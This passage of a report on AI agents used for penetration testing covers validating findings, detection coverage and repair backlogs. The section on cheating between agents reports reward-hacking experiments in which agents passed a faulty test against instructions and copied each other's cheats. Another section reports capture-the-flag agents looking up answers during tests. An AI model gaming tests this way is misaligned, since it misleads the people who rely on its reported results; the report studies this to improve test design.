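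GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of Irregular's targets, but not in the fully hardened ones. Zero Energy's result is consistent with this, because "hardened" can describe either a well-configured company network or a single product that many researchers have already tried to break.

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, an Active Directory study by Happe and Cito, falls between simulated and real networks. Its target is a public practice network of five virtual machines, which Happe and Cito call live because it consists of working Windows machines. The agent starts inside the network, as if an attacker had already got in, and one model plans the attack while another carries it out. Happe and Cito tested five model configurations, including GPT-4o and a pairing of GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and counted the user accounts each took over. Runs lasted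 up to two hours, and those with the o1 pairing cost between about $9 and $36 each.

Their method helps network owners decide how many times to repeat a test. They kept running each configuration until two runs in a row produced no new compromised accounts and no new leads. No configuration needed more than six runs, so they ran each one six times. An agent can also stop finding new things because it has reached the limits of its ability, so meeting this rule doesn't show that the network is safe.

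Happe and Cito also advise rebuilding the network after each run, because the agent's actions are destructive. A company can't rebuild its live network between weekly tests, so if the agent changed a password or broke a service, the next run would start from a different system. The company can avoid this by attacking a staging copy, as AISI did, provided the copy continues to match the live network. If somebody loosens a firewall rule by hand on the live network, the copy won't include the change unless somebody makes it there too.

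## Separating real findings from false ones

An attacking agent can report weaknesses faster than people can check them, and some of the reports are wrong. At the university, 7 of ARTEMIS's 22 findings weren't valid. False findings waste engineers' time and lead them to ignore the tester. In an extreme case described in *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), the makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

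### Four ways a finding can be wrong

The most obvious error is reporting a weakness that doesn't exist, usually because the agent misread some output or misunderstood the code. Sometimes the weakness exists but nobody can exploit it on the system being tested. For example, a program may include a library with a known flaw but never call the faulty function. Another control may also block the attack, such as a gateway that rejects forged requests before they reach the vulnerable program.

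A finding can also be correct except for its severity. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports on 24 combinations of model and supporting software that searched the code of a production system. Feedback from maintainers suggested that the models usually overstated severity, partly because they couldn't see every control around the code. In Agarwal's project, reviewing agents lowered the severity score in 8 of the 9 cases he measured. An inflated score can put a minor repair ahead of an urgent one.

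A dismissed finding may become valid later. For example, the owner may reject a finding because a firewall blocks the attack, and somebody may then loosen the firewall. The owner should therefore record the reason for each dismissal and reopen the finding when drift monitoring detects a change to the control that justified dismissing it.

### Confirming a finding

The best first check on a finding is to reproduce the attack's effect. *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) describes a web-testing agent that does this for cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The agent opens the attacked page in a real browser and looks for signs that the code ran, rather than relying on its own judgment of whether the attack worked. When an attack can't be run safely, or at all, the system in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) lists the conditions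 it couldn't confirm and keeps its conclusion cautious.

A reproduction can be faulty. Agarwal's agents wrote a test to detect a secret value leaking from wolfSSL, an encryption library, but the test detected a value it had computed itself. Running the same test on a copy of the library without the weakness would expose this kind of mistake, because the test should find no leak there.

Retrieving a secret marker doesn't fully prove that an agent exploited a weakness. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied capture-the-flag puzzles, where players prove they solved a puzzle by finding a hidden string called a flag. They had two models read the logs of 1,435 attempts by six recent models. Depending on the benchmark, the logs showed a working exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags. Not all the rest were cheating, since agents sometimes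 worked out a flag by reasoning alone. But an owner who plants a marker record in a database should check the agent's commands as well as the marker, to learn which weakness let the agent in.

The next step is to check the finding in a way that doesn't rely on the agent that reported it. If an agent claims that a port is open to the internet, an ordinary program outside the network can try to connect to it. When the checker has to be another model, it should get the claim and access to the system, but not the first agent's argument. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* warns that a report can bias a model that judges it.

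The owner then checks the confirmed attack against the known controls. A gateway may block the attack in the live system, or the stolen account may have no access to anything important. The finding should go to a person only after this check, because people's time is the scarcest resource. That person decides how serious the weakness is and whether the owner has knowingly accepted the risk.

### What two filters keep and lose

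Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate findings, of which 50 are real. A filter keeps 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The findings it keeps then go through a second filter with the same error rates.

| Stage | Real | False | Total | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| After one filter | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| After a second, independent filter | about 40 | about 10 | 50 | 81% |
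| After a second filter that copies half of the first one's verdicts | about 43 | about 52 | 95 | 45% |

A filter that is right 90% of the time still leaves a list that is two-thirds false, because so many of the candidates were false. If half of the 1,000 candidates had been real, the same filter would have kept 500, and 450 of those would have been real.

The first filter discards 5 real findings and the independent second filter discards 4 or 5 more, so the owner misses almost a fifth of the real weaknesses. In return, people spend 25 hours checking candidates instead of 500, at half an hour each. The filters are worth using if nobody has 500 hours to spare, but the owner should know that they discard real findings.

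Galea Curmi and Wilde measured this loss by having each model re-check its own findings in a separate session. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and a later review found that 680 of them were real. Many of those 680 were duplicates of findings the model had kept. When each weakness is counted once per run, the re-check lost 455 of 4,434 confirmed weaknesses, or about 10%, the same as in the example. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security findings that survived the re-check were false or couldn't be confirmed.

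An owner can estimate how many real findings the filter wrongly rejects by having a person examine a random sample of the rejected findings. The filter must also fail safely. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes one that keeps the whole batch of findings if the model crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer. Otherwise a technical fault could delete real findings, and the shorter list would make the system look more secure than it is.

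### When the checkers share a mistake

The last row of the table covers filters that aren't independent. If the second filter copies half of the first one's verdicts, it leaves five times as many false findings as an independent one would. If it copies all of them, it removes nothing. Two checks by the same model can come close to this, because both draw on the same training and may share a wrong assumption.

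Agarwal describes a false finding in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. His agents reported a flaw that would have let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the software responded to altered ones. All ten agents assigned to review the report confirmed it. Another agent, starting afresh, then compiled the software and ran three test cases, which showed that the responses didn't differ in the way the attack required. The reviewers had all made the same false assumption about what a valid-looking message contained.

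Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In lcms2, an image colour-management library, the reviewing agents all dismissed a flaw because the smallest file known to trigger it was 174 MB, which they judged too large for a plausible attack. Agarwal overrode them. An agent told to look for smaller triggers found one of 4.8 KB, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

These cases come from one person's project and don't show how often shared mistakes occur. Using a model from a different company should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Agarwal cites research in which, when two language models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, and more capable models made more similar errors. A test that runs the software is better because its result doesn't depend on any model's output.

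### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a swarm can also influence one another through their shared record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at passing that test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the test.

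| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large to be due to chance. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and showed later agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there, 59 also cheated.

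In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

A swarm of attacking agents that grades its own success could fail in a similar way. No genuine attack can succeed on a secure system, just as no program could pass Vaid's faulty test without cheating. If one agent makes a failed attack register as a success, and the shared record marks it as accepted, other agents may copy the trick. The system's owner would then receive many false findings that seem to support one another.

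Vaid didn't test attacking agents, though, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The experiments are therefore a good reason to design a swarm carefully, but not a basis for predicting how often a swarm would invent findings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a related case in mathematics, where a shared library automatically accepted fraudulent proofs and exposed other agents to them.

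The safest arrangement is for a program outside the swarm to decide whether an attack worked, using evidence the agents can't alter. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this. Starting each test with new agents probably helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

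### The UK government pilot

A UK government pilot shows how triage, the sorting of findings by credibility and urgency, works at a larger scale. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 paper from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), describes a month of weekly hackathons across nine government organisations. GC3 is a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department. Teams had access to frontier models and built their own tools with help from AISI and the NCSC.

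The models scanned source code in public repositories and did not attack live systems. Scanning code is safe and can find a weakness before release, but it can't show how the running service is configured or whether another control blocks the attack. It would never find the supplier's firewall rule, which an engineer loosened by hand. AISI ran into the same limit when it reviewed its own platform's code. Singapore's government uses one AI tool to run penetration tests on about 2,000 government systems and another to scan source code, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore shifts cyber strategy after UNC3886 attacks, deploys AI security tools* (2026).

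Three of the British teams worked in different ways. One passed each repository through six agents (triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary). Each agent read and challenged the previous one's work, and in one case the pipeline downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. Because each agent starts from the previous one's output, the six are not independent filters. A team member also checked every line, reconfirmed that the weakness was exposed, and dealt with the false positives.

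Another team started with conventional scanners, which look for things like stored passwords, outdated components and risky code patterns. A model treated the results as leads and read the code behind them. Sub-agents then tried to combine separate findings into attack paths, and a last stage judged whether each finding was viable. This design gives the model evidence it didn't produce, although relying too heavily on the scanners could mean missing flaws they don't detect. A third team turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions, so that different people would examine different repositories in the same way.

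The pilot produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The findings included ways to bypass logins, expose data and run code remotely. In one repository supporting an important digital service, an outsider could have made the automated release system run code by posting a comment on a proposed change. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

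The total includes some weaknesses that departments already knew about and had other controls for, so not all of them were new and exploitable. GC3 gives no breakdown and doesn't say how many candidates the teams rejected. It reports that agents generated candidates "far faster than humans can validate them", and that weak filtering moved the work onto security teams that were already stretched. The teams coped by choosing targets carefully and removing low-confidence findings before a person saw them.

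GC3 also concluded that the model matters less than how people use it, and that many models at or near the frontier perform about equally well at scanning code. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results only partly support this. Better instructions and a map of how the code fits together nearly doubled the real weaknesses a small model found, from 13 to 25.5 per run. GPT-5.5 found 80 with or without them, so good design may not be enough to bring a weak model level with a strong one.

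The government has since expanded the work. On 1 December 2026, CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reported results from 18 departments under the name Project Dromos and another £24 million for AI-powered defences. Moise (2026), in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie*, cites parliamentary papers saying that two pilots found 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories. The first pilot was probably GC3's, since GC3 had announced a second phase with more departments.

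### Measuring what a tester misses

Confirming findings shows how many are real, but not how many weaknesses the tester missed. The system's owner can estimate this by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the tester finds. Suppose the owner plants 20, and the tester finds 14 (70%) along with 28 real weaknesses. If the real ones are as hard to find as the planted ones, the system had about 28/0.7 = 40 real weaknesses, about 12 of which the tester missed.

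With only 20 planted weaknesses, this estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so 5 to 30 real weaknesses could remain. The assumption that planted and real weaknesses are equally hard to find matters even more. People tend to plant obvious flaws in single machines, while the most damaging real weaknesses may be attack paths. The owner should therefore plant whole attack paths too, and report the detection rate separately for each kind.

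When testers plant weaknesses in software, they need to check any other findings before counting them as false. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found most of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in open-source software. They also found 18 real weaknesses that the organisers had not planted, according to Galea Curmi and Wilde.

Comparing several testers on the same system also indicates what each one misses. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 separate security weaknesses across all their models. The best model found 60% of them in two runs, and 14% were found by only one model. The true total is unknown, so the best model probably found less than 60% of all the weaknesses present.

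Using a different method can reveal more than using another model. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) combined software that works out which inputs would make a program misbehave with a language model that gave the software the information it needed about the program's environment. Together they found 221 reproducible bugs in eleven web applications. When asked to look for bugs directly, the same model found 1,824 but missed a third of the 221. Most of the missed bugs involved unusual inputs that are easy to overlook when reading code.

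### Remembered and looked-up answers

A test loses value once its answers are public, because a model may have seen them in training or an agent may look them up during the test. To avoid this, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tested agents on new puzzles in five live capture-the-flag competitions in 2025. With the same three models and two agent designs, success rates averaged 6.3% on the live puzzles and 14.4% on a benchmark of reused ones.

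Memory may explain part of the difference, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of puzzle difficulty. When they told agents to ignore anything they remembered about a reused puzzle, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the instruction might also have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge.

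The evidence that agents look up answers is much clearer. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its success rate on the reused puzzles almost doubled, from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a published solution. One agent installed a software package that contained the benchmark's answers and read the flag from it. The agents retrieved the answers during the test, although He and colleagues list these cases as memorisation.

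The models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025. Milner and colleagues studied 2026 models and found 127 flags that appeared only in a model's reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled 9. Direct recall therefore seems fairly rare, although a model could remember how to solve a puzzle without remembering its flag.

An owner choosing a tester should give little weight to a high score on a public benchmark. A test with newly planted weaknesses is more informative, provided the list of weaknesses stays off the network the agent is searching. The owner also needs to replace the weaknesses from time to time, because an agent that keeps notes between tests may have a record of where they were.

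## Testing whether defenders notice an attack

A confirmed attack path shows that an attacker could get in, but not whether the defenders would notice in time. The defences may block an action or log it for somebody to find later. They may also alert someone, who may then respond, for instance by disconnecting the compromised machine.

Each of these results can occur without the next. If a firewall blocks an attacker's connection but raises no alert, nobody learns that an attacker is inside the network and trying other routes. A log entry that nobody reads helps investigators after the theft but doesn't prevent it. An owner who sees "pass" in a simulation report should ask which result it means. The security consultancy NetSPI's guide *How to Paint a Comprehensive Threat Detection Landscape* recommends recording where prevention or detection fails to lead to an alert or a response.

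### From an action to a response

Suppose an attacking agent has logged in to the server that the supplier's firewall rule exposed. It creates a scheduled task so its program runs again after a restart. Several things must work before anyone responds.

The server first needs a sensor, usually an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which records what programs do on a machine and can block some of it. Some products don't cover every machine. In a 2022 evaluation by MITRE, 8 of 30 products didn't support Linux (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*).

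The sensor's record must then reach the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs centrally, and it must contain the right details. SANS, a security training company, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, the digital fingerprints of files, and could not have found any because those logs never contain them.

Next, the record has to match a detection rule, a standing query that checks each record for signs of an attack. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 rules from Sigma, a widely used public collection, and found that 12 (4%) were broken. The security company CardinalOps reports that, on average, 13% of the rules companies have installed can never fire (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*). Both figures can be right, because even a sound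 rule fails if the company doesn't collect the data it needs.

Finally, an analyst has to open the alert and recognise the attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites figures from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from real attacks (about 2 to 13 a day), while 49% were correct matches on legitimate business activity. Administrators create scheduled tasks too, so a hurried analyst could easily close this alert as routine.

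All these failures look the same from outside, because nobody responds. The owner has to check each stage to learn what to repair, since rewriting a detection rule is useless if the log never arrived. The check requires a timed record of every command, the machines it affected and whether it succeeded, which Damodaran and Rowe call a proof of attack. Without that record, the owner can't tell whether an alert is missing because detection failed or because the simulated action failed.

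### MITRE's measures

MITRE has evaluated commercial EDR products since 2018 by imitating the attacks of known groups. In the detection test, the whole attack runs without interference, and products can block it only in a separate protection test. If a product blocked the third step of an attack during the detection test, evaluators could not tell whether it would have detected the fourth.

Shen and colleagues explain the measures MITRE used. Telemetry coverage is the number of steps that a product recorded without flagging them as malicious. Analytic coverage is the number that it flagged as malicious. Visibility is the number that it detected at all. In the 2022 evaluation, MITRE counted only the most informative detection for each step, so visibility was the sum of the other two.

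The following invented test has ten steps:

| Step | Minute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the exposed server | 0 | Logged |
| List the server's accounts | 2 | Logged |
| Create a scheduled task | 5 | Alert at minute 9 |
| Search files for passwords | 8 | Nothing |
| Copy a stored password | 12 | Nothing |
| Scan the internal network | 15 | Alert at minute 16 |
| Log in to the database machine | 25 | Logged |
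| Read the customer records | 30 | Alert at minute 45 |
| Compress the records | 34 | Alert at minute 35 |
| Send the records out of the network | 40 | Alert at minute 41 |

Telemetry coverage is 3, analytic coverage is 5 and visibility is 8, or 80% of the 10 steps. Shen and colleagues divide analytic coverage by the number of visible steps, which gives 5/8, or 62.5%, compared with 50% of all steps. That ratio can be misleading by itself, because it would rise to 100% if the product stopped logging the three steps that raised no alert.

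Vendors can also count results in ways that flatter their products. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of MITRE's 2020 evaluation, but Shen and colleagues found that its product missed 22 of the 174 substeps within them and raised no alarm for another 88. The categories have since changed. In the 2025 evaluation, "None" means that the product raised no alert, even if it may have logged the activity, according to Sophos, one of the vendors. Five of the ten steps above would now count as "None". Several vendors still advertised scores of 100% in particular categories, according to SecurityWeek.

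### Time to detect and time to respond

Coverage doesn't show whether the defenders acted soon enough. Suppose the first alert appears at minute 9 and the attacker steals the customer records at minute 40. An analyst opens the alert at minute 50 and disconnects the server at minute 65. The time to detect, from the start of the attack to the first alert, is 9 minutes. The time to respond, from that alert to the disconnection, is 56 minutes. The response comes 25 minutes too late to stop the theft.

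The defenders had 31 minutes between the first alert and the theft of the records. Adding alerts for the five steps that raised none would have improved the coverage score, but opening the existing alert sooner might have prevented the theft. An early alert is also more useful than a late one, although both count equally toward analytic coverage.

MITRE's protection tests also show that products can block an attack but do so late. In two of the 2022 scenarios, 21 of 22 products eventually blocked the attack. Shen and colleagues judged when the attacker's intent had become obvious in each scenario. By that point, 19 products had blocked the first attack, but only about half had blocked the second. MITRE's published results up to 2022 marked some alerts as delayed but didn't give the length of the delay or the number of false alarms, so owners need to measure both on their own networks.

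### Repeating known techniques

Caldera and Atomic Red Team let an owner run the same simulated actions after every change to the defences. *Defenses in Summary*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, suggests both for recurring tests. Atomic Red Team is a library of short tests, each linked to an ATT&CK technique. The operator runs a test from the command line, checks for an alert, and runs a clean-up command. Caldera runs longer, planned attacks from a central server that controls small programs on the machines under test.

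In their 2020 survey of eleven open-source emulators, Zilberman and colleagues counted the techniques each tool offered for each tactic:

| Tactic | Atomic Red Team | Caldera | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the defences | 24 | 3 | 10 |
| Surviving a restart | 20 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Exploring the system | 17 | 11 | 8.4 |
| Lateral movement | 6 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Sending data out | 4 | 1 | 1.1 |
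| Total, including five other tactics | 105 | 41 | 48 |

The totals count a technique once for each tactic it serves, so they aren't shares of the 266 techniques then in ATT&CK. Zilberman and colleagues nevertheless described the emulators' overall coverage as very low. Caldera was among the emulators that needed the antivirus software switched off. The counts are six years old, but the imbalance between tactics is still worth checking for. Testing with a tool that mostly explores the network gives little evidence of whether defenders would notice stolen data leaving it.

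Running techniques one at a time can also make the defences look worse than they are. Some EDR products block an attack only after several suspicious steps. In MITRE's 2022 protection tests, 12 of 22 products stopped the attack in a two-step test, while 21 stopped it in each of the two longer tests. The steps in the short test were also harder to distinguish from an administrator's normal work, so its length explains only part of the difference. An owner should test whole attack paths as well as single techniques.

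### Why one successful detection is not enough

An attacker can carry out the same technique in ways that leave different traces. Shen and colleagues found an extreme case in Archive Collected Data, a technique in which the attacker packs up stolen files before sending them out. Every product detected it in MITRE's 2020 evaluation, but only 1 of 30 detected the version used in 2022.

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes MITRE's attempt to measure this problem. Security teams often colour a technique green on a chart of ATT&CK if they have a rule for it. MITRE's new method instead lists the known implementations of each technique, which are ways of performing it that differ in what they do to the system. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task with a command-line program or by changing the Windows registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and the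 rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8.

Even within one implementation, a small change to a command may defeat a rule. Uetz and colleagues rewrote the commands that the Sigma rules were meant to detect, without changing what the commands did. They completely evaded 110 of the 292 rules and partly evaded another 19, or 44% in all. The rules dated from February 2021, and the Sigma community has revised many since. But a rule that looks for an exact piece of text is still easy to avoid, while a rule broad enough to catch every variation may also match normal work.

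Software can help write the missing rules. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with an existing rule and looks for techniques an attacker might use instead of the one the rule detects. It selects techniques that belong to the same family in ATT&CK, have similar descriptions, or need the same conditions to work. It discards those that don't apply to the owner's systems, finds the closest Atomic Red Team test for each of the rest, and has a language model write a rule based on that test. About 92% of the new rules detected the intended behaviour despite variations in technique. The system covers only documented techniques, so it can't write rules for an entirely new attack.

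### Amazon's Autonomous Threat Analysis

A scripted test that raises an alert this week will probably raise it next week too, even if the detection rule depends on one easily changed word in the command. An adaptive agent can change the command after each alert and try again. If it creates a scheduled task in eight ways and only those that use one particular program raise alerts, the rule's owner knows that the rule detects the program rather than the creation of the task.

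Amazon has automated both sides of this process in its internal system, Autonomous Threat Analysis. According to Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses AI agents to anticipate and counter cyber threats*, the system began as a 48-hour prototype at an internal hackathon in August 2024. Attacking agents run real commands on test systems that imitate Amazon's production systems but are isolated from them and from customer data. Defending agents check the existing rules, and any new ones they write, against the resulting logs. Each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed workflow. Timestamped logs from specific machines must support every claim that an attack ran, and a person approves any change before it reaches production.

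Amazon's main example is the reverse shell, a connection from a compromised machine back to the attacker, who uses it to send commands. The attacking agents successfully ran 37 variants written in Python. In a second round, the system generated 64 variants to test one detection rule and developed a better version of the rule. The new rule scored 1.00 for both precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alert) when tested on the 64 variants and one hour of production audit records.

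These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Amazon doesn't mention holding back any variants while the system developed the rule, so the score may not predict how well the rule would detect a 65th variant. An hour is also too short to establish a low rate of false alarms. A rule that averaged 72 false alarms a day would still produce none in about one hour out of twenty. Uetz and colleagues used a more demanding test for AMIDES, their software for spotting activity that resembles a known attack but matches no rule. On four weeks of events from a network of more than 50,000 users, it detected 70% of their rewritten attacks without a false alarm.

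The gain in speed is easier to accept. Amazon reports that the whole process takes about four hours instead of weeks of manual work, a reduction of 96%. The system runs 10 to 30 variations at once, and testing one rule takes one to three hours. When an attack fails to run, the agents usually get it working within three more attempts. An owner could therefore test a rule against many variations before relying on it. But the system tests sensors, logs and rules in an isolated environment, so it can't show whether a busy analyst would act on the alert.

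### When defenders know about the test

People who expect an attack may watch more closely, or they may let suspicious actions through, as the university's staff did in the ARTEMIS trial. Shen and colleagues warn that defenders who know about an attack beforehand can also adjust their software's settings to suit it. MITRE marks alerts that appeared only after someone changed the configuration during an evaluation.

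Secrecy matters less when the owner is testing a detection rule, provided nobody adjusts the rule for the test. A test of the analysts should come without warning, but a few coordinators need to know about it so they can stop it if it causes damage and reveal it before the analysts shut down an important system. Zilberman and colleagues call these coordinators a white team.

Frequent unannounced tests can also lead analysts to dismiss real attacks as tests. Suppose that analysts receive 48 alerts a day from simulated attacks and 2 from real ones. Anyone who dismisses all 50 as tests will be right 96% of the time and miss every real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which could give early warning of overload. If it rises after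 the owner increases the number of tests, the analysts probably have too many alerts. The rate doesn't count alerts that they dismiss too quickly, so the owner should also track how many simulated attacks they correctly investigate.

Analysts may ask for an exclusion, which makes a detection rule ignore a particular circumstance, such as activity by the testing tool. Exclusions tend to outlast the reason for them. In nine years of changes to the Sigma rules, Dhananjeyan and U found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. The researchers estimate that 87% are still in force after three years. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's path just by choosing a suitable file name. An exclusion for a testing tool could also hide an attacker who imitates the tool or takes control of it.

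It is safer to let the rule raise its alert and filter out test alerts afterwards. For routine tests of rules, software can compare each alert with the proof of attack and remove the alert from the analysts' queue only if the time, machine and command all match. The owner can then reserve the analysts' attention for occasional unannounced attacks. Alerts from these attacks go through the normal queue, and the coordinators reveal that they were tests only after the analysts have decided what to do.

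## Repairing weaknesses and repeating the attack

Testing makes a system more secure only when somebody repairs the weaknesses found. Attacking agents can now find and confirm weaknesses faster than engineers can deal with them.

In May 2026, the NCSC published *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* for organisations considering such tools. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the agency warned that finding weaknesses doesn't automatically improve security, and can even make it worse if the organisation has no process for managing, ranking and repairing them. The NCSC wants organisations to ask first what they are trying to achieve and whether AI is the best way to achieve it. It also tells them to consider what the model can access, whether information could leak, and which laws apply. For most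 organisations, it considers installing existing updates and controlling access more important than hunting for unknown flaws.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a company's tests produce 40 confirmed findings a week and its engineers can repair 25. The backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 after a year. If the engineers repair findings in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of the year waits about 31 weeks to be repaired.

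Recent data suggest that many organisations are in this position. Verizon's 2026 data breach report covers how more than 13,000 organisations handled the weaknesses that CISA lists as known to have been exploited. The median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The organisations fully repaired 26% of these weaknesses in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

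That fall doesn't necessarily mean that engineers did less. The median number of listed weaknesses an organisation had to repair rose from 11 to 16. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, a typical organisation may have made as many repairs as before while the list grew. (This is only a rough comparison, because it applies an overall percentage to a median.)

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software, shows the same imbalance. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Repairs took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The low number of repairs is unsurprising because many of the reports were recent.

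The count was still low in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, while its dashboard gave 421. Either figure is under 2% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had announced by then. Most of those had never reached a maintainer because people hadn't yet checked them, so the shortage is of reviewers as well as repairers. (Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data for ranking vulnerabilities.)

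Companies can repair their own code faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers or coordinate with an outside maintainer. Anthropic reports that customers used another of its models to repair more than 2,100 weaknesses in their own code in three weeks.

A large backlog is less alarming if most of it can safely wait. The NCSC notes that more than 40,000 weaknesses entered the public catalogue in 2025, while CISA listed about 400 as newly exploited. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* cites a similar estimate from FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. By that estimate, only about 7% of the weaknesses disclosed in 2026 were known to have been exploited or were judged likely enough to be. If that share applied to the company above, its engineers would have about three urgent repairs a week and plenty of time to make them. The company's real share is probably higher, because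 the attacking agent has already shown that the weaknesses it confirmed can be exploited. The public lists also leave out a company's own mistakes, such as the supplier's firewall rule.

Atkinson, head of security at the Center for Internet Security, recommends that every postponed repair have a named owner, a written explanation of why other defences make the delay tolerable, and an expiry date. The decision to postpone should reopen automatically if attackers start using the weakness.

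### One repair that closes many paths

Attack paths give the owner another way to choose what to repair. Suppose an outsider can break into any of four servers, each through a different weakness. All four lead to the same file server, which holds an administrator's password. The administrator's account opens the customer database, the payroll system and the backups, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 attack paths.

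| Repair | Paths closed |
|---|---|
| Fix the weakness in one of the four servers | 3 of 12 |
| Stop the administrator's account from opening one of the three targets | 4 of 12 |
| Remove the password from the file server and change it | 12 of 12 |

Fixing the stored password protects all three targets, but a scanner might rate that weakness "medium" and the four server weaknesses "high". An owner who followed those ratings could fix three servers and close nine paths, and an attacker could still reach all three targets through the fourth server.

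The smallest set of steps whose removal separates the attacker from the targets is called a minimum cut. In this example it contains one step, but in a real network it may contain many, and some may be impossible to remove. For example, if a nightly backup job needs the stored password, the owner has to restrict the account's access to each of the three targets instead.

*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes software that shows an administrator an attack path and asks which of its steps can be removed. The software then shows another path that is still open, and repeats this until no open paths remain or it reaches a limit on the number of questions. Ngo proves that finding the best order of questions is computationally intractable, so the software relies on approximations for large networks.

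An attacking agent that records its progress as a graph can help find steps that several attack paths share. The agent in *Thinking in Graphs* ranks each step by how often it lies on the shortest routes between other points. Removing the highest-ranked step doesn't necessarily close every attack path.

When attack paths have no step in common, repairing an early step usually protects more than repairing a late one. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) simulated repairs at different points along attack paths and found that early repairs reduced the expected harm most. This makes sense because an attacker can do damage at each machine along the path.

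The graph contains only the paths somebody has found, and it goes out of date as people change the network. In the example, the four servers remain vulnerable after the owner removes the password. If another administrator leaves a password on the file server next month, all 12 paths may reopen. Removing the shared step gives the owner time to make the other repairs, which are still needed.

### From the cause to the new baseline

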